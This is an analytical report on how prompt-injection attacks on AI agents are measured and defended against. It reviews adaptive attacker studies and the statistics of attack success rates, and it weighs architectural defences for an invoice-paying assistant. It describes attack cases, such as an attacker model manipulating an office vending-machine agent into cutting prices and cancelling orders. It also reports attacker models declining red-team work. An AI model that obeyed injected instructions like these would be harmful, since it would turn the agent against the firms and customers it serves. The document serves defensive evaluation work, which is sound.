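Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It trained against a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and a defender earned one when it resisted and finished its original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. GPT-Red could change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and could query the defender only a limited number of times.

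OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded substantially more often than the human participants had. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans when it had only one try and could not query the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

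GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that sets prices and takes orders over Slack. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is one anecdote from the attacker's own developer, but it affects how to interpret an attempt budget. Anyone who can buy the same payables assistant, or build a close imitation, can practise on it in private, and the company's logs would then contain only the finished attack. A small budget that assumes the company will notice failed tries would therefore understate the risk.

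OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it with filters and other outside protections switched off. Three of the results differ a lot:

| OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Replaying the competition's stored human attacks | Resisted all, after a correction of one grading error |
| GPT-Red writing new attacks in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
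| Attacks, datasets and a task domain held back from training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row is deliberately harsh because it includes the strongest attacks GPT-Red had found. The middle row is closest to a proper adaptive test, but its attacker had also supplied training material for GPT-5.6, so it was not new to the model. The 4% is also an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds could be much higher, as with Opus 4.5. A vendor could honestly use any of the three rows to advertise GPT-5.6.

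### Low rates from weak attackers

According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), two earlier methods for training attackers found no successful attacks on frontier models. With no successes, the attacker received no reward and could not learn. A developer testing with either method would have measured an attack success rate of 0% because the attacker was weak, not because the model was robust.

Hofer and colleagues paired 20 user tasks with 16 attacker goals in AgentDojo, matched by domain, to get 80 combinations, and had a model search for injections that would work on GPT-5. When the smaller GPT-5-mini did the searching, a single injection meant to work across many tasks succeeded in 0.4% of runs. With GPT-5 as the attacker and nothing else changed, the rate was 4.7%, nearly twelve times as high. The tester's choice of attacker could therefore have determined whether the assistant met a 1% limit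 on attack success.

Part of the problem is that models with safety training may decline to attack. GPT-5-mini sometimes returned nothing or refused, and occasionally wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust the injection. Changes to the setup cut such failures from about 47% to 23% of the unsuccessful searches. The final ASR alone does not show that the attacker sometimes declined to attack.

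The 4.7% average also doesn't show how widely the successes were spread. Hofer and colleagues ran four independent searches, each with up to five rounds of revised candidates, and tried each resulting injection six times. The general-purpose injections worked at least once on 30% of the 80 combinations. Injections tailored to one combination had almost the same average, 4.5%, but worked on only about 14%, so they succeeded more reliably in fewer places. An attacker targeting one company would prefer reliability, while one sending the same email to ten thousand companies would prefer breadth.

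The general-purpose injections never worked on GPT-5 in the travel domain, which the search had not trained on, and attacks that another method had developed on a small open model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker without access to the target model, or a good substitute, will find it harder to succeed. However, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had broken the most vulnerable models rarely worked on the robust ones.

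### Google DeepMind's swarm of attackers

By late 2026, recent models were resisting nearly all the stored attacks from the competition. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers had still not largely solved the problem.

The test set has 100 scenarios built from a library of 249 invented tools in 53 domains, such as banking, tutoring and home lighting. Each scenario pairs a user's task in one domain with an attacker's goal in an unrelated one. In one example, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The attacker's injection goes in the last tool response the agent receives during the user's task. Code counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls the right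 tool in its next turn with almost exactly the right values.

The goals are deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger because the request looks malicious, but still follow instructions from a web page. A harmless goal doesn't trigger that kind of refusal, so the test measures whether the model resists the web page's instructions. Kurakin and colleagues add that several harmless-looking steps can combine into a harmful one.

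Sixteen copies of an attacking model, in eight teams of two, work on each scenario at once. They see how the defender responded, share notes and look up the best attempts so far. Each copy gets 20 tries, up to 320 in total per scenario, and the search stops at the first success. The attackers start with approaches that worked on an older Gemini model.

The defenders were four of Google's own models and three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The attackers were four Gemini models of increasing ability. The figures below are the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which the defender resisted every attempt.

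| Defending model | Three weaker Gemini attackers, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11–17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70–82 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73–77 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 7–9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7–8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3–7 | 1 | 1 |

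Gemini 4 Argon appeared to resist every attack from the three weaker attackers. A second set of results in the same report gives 99.1% rather than 100% against one of them, so at most about one scenario was breached. A tester who used only these attackers would have had no reason to doubt the result. When Argon itself was the attacker, its defenses failed in 13 scenarios within 150 tries.

Another 21 failed in the remaining 170 tries. So the failures did not tail off as the budget grew, and 66 is only the figure when the tries ran out. The same is true of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which fell from 34 to 10. Nobody knows what these numbers would be at 1,000 tries, and an attacker hoping to redirect large payments might well consider that many tries worthwhile.

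Two smaller experiments suggest that the headline numbers could be lower still. The attackers in the table used a fixed stock of approaches. When Argon instead started with an empty stock and added each successful approach as it went, the number of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts fell from 34 to 5. The experiment tested no other defender, so how far Argon's own 66 would fall is unknown. In the second experiment, Argon's resistance to attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 100 to 92 when the attacker could read Argon's reasoning, which matters for products that show that reasoning to users.

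The study may also overstate the danger. Argon might have resisted more often if the goal had been plainly criminal, such as emptying a bank account, instead of recording a false heart rate. This limitation matters less for the payables assistant than for many other agents, because changing a supplier's account number looks like routine clerical work. The scenarios were synthetic, with tools and tasks written by Gemini. Most importantly, Google DeepMind switched off the filters and other defences outside the Gemini models, so the results describe the models alone, not the product customers use.

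The report includes one test with those outside defences on. An attacker based on GLM-5.3, given 25 tries per scenario, broke Gemini 3.6 Flash, as customers get it through Google's cloud service, in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The main study found 99 failures out of 100, but its scenarios, goals, attacker and budget were all different, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the defences.

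Google DeepMind tested mostly Google's models. The report's unflattering findings are credible, since a company has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its newest product. Its ranking still favours Google, with Argon as both the best defender and the best attacker, and it includes no OpenAI or Anthropic models for comparison.

### What developers report about current models

Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's own safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, for the claim that the competition's attacks are close to exhausted. Recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude have attack success rates below 1% on them. These rates come from replaying stored attacks that were finished before the test began, so there is no attempt budget in the adaptive sense. OpenAI's clean result for GPT-5.6 also comes from stored human attacks. Gray Swan had also shared attack data with the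 developers to help them make their models more robust, which was sensible but makes replaying the attacks less informative.

The two Google documents, a month apart, report compatible results that look very different. One reports an attack success rate below 1%, measured on old attacks. The other reports that Argon failed in 34% of scenarios, where a scenario counts as a failure if any of 320 new attempts succeeded. A customer who reads only the first would conclude that there is almost nothing left to worry about.

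None of the four studies above that used adaptive attackers and reported attack success rates, from Gray Swan, ETH Zurich, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. Results for older models from the same companies are a poor substitute. Robustness has often improved between versions, but *INFUSE* found that GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%, so a more capable model is not automatically more robust.

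### Using a rate as an exit condition

A failed test is stronger evidence than a pass, so an attack success rate (ASR) is most useful as a reason to withhold a permission. The resistance that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 showed in the DeepMind study does not justify letting an assistant pay invoices. If an assistant built on either model can do so safely, the protection must come from outside the model.

Rates are also useful for comparisons, as long as the attacker, scenarios, budget and success check stay the same. For example, a company choosing between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon can compare their rates of 10 and 66. Comparing Argon's rate with the under 4% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 would be uninformative because the tests were different, even though the numbers look comparable.

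When the company is deciding whether to grant a permission, a low attack success rate shows only that a particular attacker with a particular budget mostly failed. It does not predict how often real attacks will succeed, which also depends on how many criminals try, what they can see and how much they stand to gain. Even if the rate per attempt is low, an attacker who can make thousands of attempts may still succeed, and 100 scenarios are too few to establish a rate as low as 1%. The rate also does not measure the size of the loss, since a false entry in a health tracker counts the same as a €50,000 payment in another test.

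A good result can also become outdated, sometimes without any change to the defended system. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 100 to 87 because a stronger attacker became available, in this case Argon itself. Each new frontier model may make earlier tests outdated in the same way. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at injection attacks correlates with its skill at other kinds of hacking. The finding is tentative because it is based on only five attackers, but if it holds up, a jump in hacking benchmark scores would be an easy way to tell that old injection tests need repeating.

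For the payables assistant, a usable condition would have to cover the whole deployed product, including the model, prompt, tools and filters. The attacks would aim to cause the losses the company fears, such as a changed account number or a payment to the wrong party, and code would check the accounting system afterwards. A change would count as a failure even if the assistant reported it. Someone other than the vendor would run the attacks, using the strongest attacker available and letting it practise on a copy of the product and apply lessons from one scenario to the next. The company would publish the share of scenarios broken at several attack budgets, to show whether that share was still rising, and would repeat the test whenever the model, the tools or the best available attacker changed.

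That test is expensive, probably too expensive for a firm that processes forty invoices a week. Vendors could pay for it and share the results with all their customers, but each customer connects the assistant to different systems, and the results would apply less well the more a customer had changed its setup.

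## Turning an attack success rate into a threshold

Suppose a tester runs that test on the accounts-payable assistant, and 1% of the injected invoices get it to change an account number or pay the wrong party. The company must then decide whether 1% is low enough to let the assistant pay without approval. That depends on how many tries attackers will make, how many trials the 1% is based on, and how much each successful attack costs.

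### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose invoice fails can send another. If every try has the same chance p of succeeding, and no try affects the others, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 1% attack success rate, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in 100. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% rate for Anthropic's browser agent against an adaptive attacker and calls it a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. That description is fair when an attacker can send 100 emails for free.

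Measured rates also climb with more tries, but less steeply. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by Gray Swan, which ran the public competition, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives later ones for newer models. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface come from Anthropic's own system card. Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five attacks 25 times each on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The last column below applies the formula to each single-try rate.

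| Model | Success in one try | Tries | Measured success | Success by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99.9% |

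Rounding may explain part of the gap at the lowest rates, but not the gaps at 100 or 200 tries. The main reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose 100 companies use the assistant, and one has set it up so badly that every injected invoice works, while the other 99 are immune. The average rate per try is 1%. An attacker who picks a company at random and sends it 100 invoices has a 1% chance of success, but the formula gives 63%. Because (1 − p)^k curves upward as p changes, averaging it over unequal targets always gives a higher chance of failure than putting the average rate into the formula. The formula therefore overstates what an attacker gains by repeating tries against one target. But an attacker who sends one invoice to each of the 100 companies is certain to hit the weak one.

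*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to forecast the success rate of repeated jailbreak attempts. The method assumes that each harmful request has its own fixed success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where a small α means that many requests are very hard to break. Using 100 tries per request, the method forecast the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong.

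The same law gives a rough forecast for Claude Opus 4.5. Its unbroken share fell from 66.4% at ten tries to 37% at 100. Another tenfold increase would cut it by the same factor, to about 21%, for an attack success rate of around 79% at 1,000 tries. This forecast could easily be off by ten points because it extrapolates from only two data points using a law for jailbreaks.

The formula understates the risk from an adaptive attacker, whose later tries are better than the first. In the DeepMind study, where the attackers shared notes, Kurakin and colleagues broke 13 of Gemini 4 Argon's 100 scenarios within 150 tries. If the chance per try had stayed constant, they would have broken about 26 by the 320th try. They actually broke 34, though part of that difference may be luck. But a company can make later tries harder, for example by blocking a sender after the first suspicious invoice.

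The company should decide how many tries it expects a determined attacker to make, and have the tester make that many. It should not compute its risk over 100 tries from a single-try rate, because the two effects act in opposite directions and nobody knows their sizes for a given assistant.

### When no attack succeeds

Sometimes no attack succeeds in testing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero, and how high it could plausibly be depends on the number of trials.

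If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n version to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For 129 clean scenarios the bound is 2.3%, so the Opus 5 result is compatible with a true rate as high as about one scenario in 44. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single successful attack raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4,700 trials to support the same 0.1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a general form with an adjustable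 confidence level. The 3 becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

In an adaptive test, each trial is a whole campaign against one scenario. If the company wants assurance against attackers who make 320 tries, 3,000 clean trials could take 960,000 tries.

The trials also have to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Injection tests have a similar problem. If testers write 100 attacks and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 trials, but the 30 versions of one attack will tend to fail together. Statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials count as about 194 independent trials, and the bound is roughly 1.5% instead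 of 0.1%.

Selective reporting also invalidates the bound. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through a 299-trial test without a successful attack. If a vendor tests 20 trivially different versions of that assistant, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The company should therefore ask for the results of every test the vendor ran, with the number of trials fixed in advance.

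Even a perfectly run test covers only the attackers who took part in it. Two weaker attackers broke none of Gemini 4 Argon's 100 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 3%. The strongest attacker broke 13 scenarios and then 34. The 3% bound was reasonable for the two weaker attackers, but not for all attackers.

This is easy to overlook because the rule comes from medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. An attacker who looks harder for a weakness in the assistant changes how often it fails, whereas researchers who look harder for adverse events don't change how often a drug harms people.

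Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate how much evidence of safety a failed attack provides. If an attack procedure breaks an unsafe assistant nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten, a failed attack raises the odds that the assistant is safe ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts that each produce harm once in 1,000 tries on an unsafe model and half as often on a safe one, the tester would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful result to shift the odds as much. A procedure that fails equally often against safe and unsafe systems gives no evidence, however often the tester repeats it, and the weaker attackers' results against Argon were close to that. Improving the attacker may therefore be much more efficient than adding trials. However, nobody knows in advance how often a new attacker would break an unsafe version of the product,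 so the ninefold figure is only an illustration.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares several upper bounds on the total probability of kinds of failure that have not yet appeared in a test. One bound depends on how many kinds of failure testers have seen exactly once. If new kinds are still turning up one at a time, others probably remain. Another bound stays valid however often the tester checks the running total, which makes it safer than 3/n for a test with no fixed end. In the paper's experiment, however, each trial drew 3,000 sessions at random from a fixed population of 4,961. Random sampling suits ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a date on an invoice, but not attacks, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately.

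### From a rate to a loss

A rate becomes a threshold only when the company knows what it can afford to lose. The simplest calculation is:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × success rate per attempt × loss per success

Suppose the assistant receives 200 injected invoices a year, 1% of them work, and each success costs €50,000 (all three figures are invented). The company then suffers an average of two successful attacks a year, for an expected loss of 200 × 0.01 × €50,000, or €100,000. This holds whether or not the attempts are independent, as long as 1% is the right rate for the invoices that criminals really send.

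Now suppose the company can tolerate a loss of €1,000 a year. It could reduce the success rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 clean trials to show. Or it could leave the rate at 1%, which takes 299 clean trials to show, and have the payment software limit the loss from each successful attack to €500.

| Success rate per attempt | Clean trials needed to show it | Yearly loss at €50,000 per success | Yearly loss at €500 per success |
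|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | €500,000 | €5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | €100,000 | €1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | €10,000 | €100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | €1,000 | €10 |

In general, the number of clean trials needed is about 3 × attempts × loss per success ÷ tolerable loss, so halving the loss per success halves the testing. The tolerable loss should depend on what the permission is worth. If clerks spend €30,000 a year of their time approving payments, the assistant breaks even at an attack success rate of 0.3%, which takes about 1,000 clean trials to test for. The company should also subtract what the clerks lose to fraudulent invoices from the assistant's expected loss.

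The €500 limit has to apply to the total one successful attack can take. The cap described earlier allows 20 payments a day of up to €500 each, so an attacker who has changed several suppliers' account numbers could collect €10,000 in a day. At €10,000 per success, the expected loss is €20,000 a year, twenty times the target, and more if nobody notices on the first day.

The number of attempts is the least reliable input, because the attackers choose it. A criminal who finds an attack that works will use it again and probably tell others. If the number of injected invoices rose from 200 to 20,000, a 1% rate and a €500 limit per success would again produce a loss of €100,000. A monthly limit on the assistant's total payments to unconfirmed accounts would hold however many invoices arrived.

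*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet occurred, warns that relying on a cautious estimate such as the 95% upper bound may lead to bad decisions. After 100 clean trials, putting that bound into the loss calculation gives 3% × 200 × €50,000, or €300,000. The company might then reject an assistant that is probably safer than its clerks, only because it has watched the clerks for longer. The paper recommends Bayesian methods, in which the analyst starts from a distribution of plausible rates and updates it with the test results.

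The estimate therefore depends on the starting assumptions. If the company starts by treating all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate after 100 clean trials is 1/102, and the expected loss is about €98,000. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about €50,000. Both are supposed to be neutral, yet the first gives about twice the loss. The paper therefore argues for using real information in the starting assumption, such as results for earlier versions of the same product. For the assistant, that would include the record of good test results that collapsed against stronger attackers.

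### Losses that an average hides

The average annual loss is a poor guide to how bad a single year could be. A company that suffers two €50,000 frauds in a typical year has an expected loss of €100,000, which it can budget or insure for. Another company lets its assistant move all its reserves, and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing €100 million. Its expected loss is also €100,000, but losing the €100 million would bankrupt it, leaving no later years to average the loss over.

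Money cannot undo some harms. A bank may recall a mistaken payment, but nobody can recall a supplier list or a payroll file once criminals have copied it, and any sum entered for that loss in the calculation is close to arbitrary. Losses can also arrive together. If 10,000 firms use the same assistant, one attack may succeed against many of them on the same day, and an insurer that expected a steady flow of claims would face them all at once. This is plausible because CAISI found that attacks it had developed in one simulated workplace also worked in three other environments.

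Averaging over different kinds of attack can also hide those that succeed less often but do more harm. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) measured the money that agents lost to simulated fraud. Workplace tasks had the lowest attack success rate, 31.7%, but the second-highest loss per success. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and it warned against ignoring the theft just because it rarely succeeded.

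The company should therefore calculate the expected loss from each outcome and add them up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an injected invoice has a 5% chance of falsifying a summary, which would cost €200, a 1% chance of diverting €50,000, and a 0.1% chance of leaking data, which would cost €2 million. The expected losses per injected invoice are €10, €500 and €2,000. The rarest outcome accounts for about 80% of the total, and a test of 300 invoices would most likely miss it.

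For the worst outcomes, some industries limit the probability itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. It also cites a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures in aviation. By the 3/n rule, showing the lower nuclear figure from operating experience alone would take three million plant-years without a death. A company that wanted a similar limit for its assistant could not show by testing that it had met the limit either, and would have to rely on the software around the model to make the worst outcomes impossible.

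### Thresholds that others have published

None of the published thresholds below gives a success rate at which an agent may make payments. AI developers' own safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model is capable of, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises as a proxy that leaves out the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's framework that defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to it. In the payables example, this would be like knowing the loss per successful attack but not the success rate.

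*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) comes closer, proposing to base thresholds for AI misuse in areas such as hacking on expected harm. It compares the harm that would happen without AI with the additional harm that AI makes possible. For biological weapons, it concludes that there is too little evidence to support a number. Invoice fraud should be much easier to quantify, since the losses are in money and companies already have records of what their clerks lose.

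Other published thresholds are not tied to a loss. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a system that is acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. Without knowing what a score of 0.25 would cost, nobody can judge whether that threshold was sensible. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs in simulation, describes a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence as deployment-grade, and about 45 trials without a failure are enough to show it. At the invented company, a 5% rate would cost €500,000 a year. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) accepts up to 20% false alarms in a method for evaluating AI systems, and counts 0 out of 20 as a pass because the upper bound is 13.9%. A company could not tolerate 20% for payments, but it is worth copying how the method fixes the tolerance before the test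 and compares it with the upper bound instead of the observed zero.

The most developed numerical limits for agents are in software that restricts their actions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call against limits before it runs. Some limits come from the user's request, such as at most $200 per transfer or three emails in total. Others come from past runs of similar tasks. The monitor counts an agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the tokens it uses. It steps in when a count would pass the 95th percentile of normal runs.

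On the hardest of four benchmarks, this cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, and on the other three to at most 1.4%. With 200 attempts a year and a loss of €200 per success, the invented company would expect to lose €6,600 a year at 16.5% and €560 at 1.4%. It would meet its €1,000 target only if its attackers resembled those in the three easier benchmarks. Most of the authors work at Perplexity, which makes AI agents, and they present the system as a proof of concept.

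Du and colleagues' monitor enforces one of its two kinds of limit more strictly than the other. It blocks any call that breaks a limit taken from the user's request. When a count passes the 95th percentile, the monitor only prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises that threshold by half, so after five interventions the threshold is 7.6 times its original value. The percentile is also based on normal behavior rather than on how much harm is acceptable. About one normal run in twenty will exceed it, while an attack that replaces one account number may need no more tool calls than a normal run.

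The stronger kind of limit has a gap where the payables assistant needs it. If the finance director asks the assistant to pay the morning's invoices, the request contains no account numbers, so the monitor has nothing to compare a payment with. The company would have to supply the account numbers itself, for instance from a list that staff have confirmed by telephone and the assistant cannot edit.

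## Guarantees from system architecture

An architectural guarantee is a property that ordinary software around a language model enforces whatever the model outputs, provided the stated assumptions are true. For example, if staff confirm suppliers' bank accounts by telephone and the payment software refuses any account not on their list, a model compromised by prompt injection can still pay only the accounts on that list. Someone has to check the assumptions, and an assistant under strict restrictions completes fewer of its tasks.

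### Planning before reading the mail

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides an agent's work between two language models and ordinary software. As *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) describes the design, a privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, a quarantined model reads untrusted material but cannot use tools, and the software checks every tool call against policies about where its arguments came from.

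Suppose the finance director asks the accounts-payable assistant to pay this morning's invoices. The privileged model receives that request and a description of the tools, but nothing from the mailbox. It could write a program like this:

```
for email in mailbox.read(today):
    invoice = read_invoice(email.pdf)    # quarantined model
    supplier = suppliers.find(invoice.supplier_name)
    order = orders.find(invoice.order_number)
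    if invoice.amount == order.amount:
        payments.send(supplier.account, invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. At the second line, it sends the PDF, including the hidden paragraph, to the quarantined model. The model may well follow the paragraph, but it can return only a supplier name, an order number and an amount. No line of the program edits supplier records or looks up other open invoices, so the paragraph cannot change the account number on file or get the supplier's other invoices paid. The paragraph's instruction about the daily summary could still work if a quarantined model writes the summary from the invoices, because the text it summarises would include the hidden paragraph.

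The interpreter also tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before the last line runs, it compares the tags with the company's policy. Suppose the policy accepts an account number only from the list that staff have confirmed, and an amount only if it matches an order that staff entered. Many invoices print an account number, and if the privileged model writes a careless program, it might pay that account. The number would carry the PDF's tag, so the interpreter would stop the payment or ask a person to approve it.

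CaMeL therefore guarantees that text in an invoice cannot add a line to the program, and that no tool call runs unless the tags on its arguments satisfy the policy. This assumes that the finance director's request is genuine, the interpreter has no relevant bugs, the tags are correct, and the policy covers the harm the company fears. CaMeL does not guarantee that the figures on the invoice are true.

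How much these defences reduce task completion and increase token use depends heavily on the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures that developers report for their own defences. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test environment, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

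Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL on five other models and found a much larger drop in completed tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the agent completed 89.5% of tasks without a defence and 38.6% with CaMeL. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest drop, from 77.2% to 52.6%. On the banking tasks, which are closest to the payables assistant's work, CaMeL completed only six or seven out of 16 with every model. Part of the reason is probably that a weaker model struggles to write a correct program for documents it has not seen.

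### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES. It applies an older idea called information-flow control, in which software labels data and carries the labels along whenever something uses the data. In FIDES, an integrity label records whether outsiders could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the less trusted integrity label, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

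FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. Its integrity policy allows a consequential call only if trusted data alone led to the call and its arguments, so it blocks a payment that the assistant's model proposes after reading an invoice. Its confidentiality policy lets the agent send information only to people entitled to read it, so it blocks an email that would send the supplier list to a stranger. Confidentiality checks alone do not stop an attacker from steering the assistant, but they limit the information the attacker can get from it.

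One untrusted invoice contaminates everything the model does afterwards, so FIDES puts untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees a name such as `#invoice_1`, which it can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If it needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a separate model that has no tools, and the software can restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker who controls that answer controls a single bit, and a company may decide to accept that risk. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* treats CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the same "dual LLM" idea, because both keep untrusted data away from the planning model.

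Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy: if two versions of the company's data look the same to an outsider, and the agent goes through the same steps on both, they still look the same to the outsider afterwards. The proof does not cover what an outsider can learn from timing or from which steps the agent takes. For example, if the assistant emails a supplier only when the company's balance is above €10,000, the email reveals something about the balance. Closing these gaps would in effect mean forbidding the agent to contact outsiders once it has read anything secret. CaMeL has the same weakness, and according to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers demonstrated two working leaks of this kind against their own system.

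The proof also assumes that the labels are correct, and that the user's messages, the model, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so attackers can tamper only with data that tools fetch.

In Costa and colleagues' main test, attackers used a fixed text against a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. Without a defence, they succeeded in 152 cases. With FIDES and its policies they succeeded in none, after the researchers discounted three cases that AgentDojo had scored as successes. With FIDES but no policy checks they succeeded in 21, about as many as against a simple defence that removes unneeded tools. So the policy checks, more than the hiding of text, explain why no attacks succeeded against the full system.

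The fixed attack text matters less here than it would for a filter, because FIDES checks labels rather than wording. The labels are a bigger concern, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, and a company has no list of the attacks it will face.

### Reducing the model's privileges to the author's

The rule that David C cites, under which a model that processes a party's text keeps only that party's privileges, is related to these designs. Narisetty and colleagues connect such restrictions to a model of computer security that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. In Biba's model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level, and a program cannot modify anything at a higher level than its own. The system needs the first rule to register that a program has read less trusted data, and the second to limit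 what the program can do afterward.

If applied strictly, the rule guarantees that an injected instruction cannot achieve anything its author could not have done directly, so the assistant is no longer a confused deputy. This requires the software to track who wrote each piece of text, including notes the assistant stored in earlier sessions, and what each author is allowed to do. If the finance director pastes a supplier's email into the chat, the software will probably treat the email as the director's own words, and the guarantee will fail.

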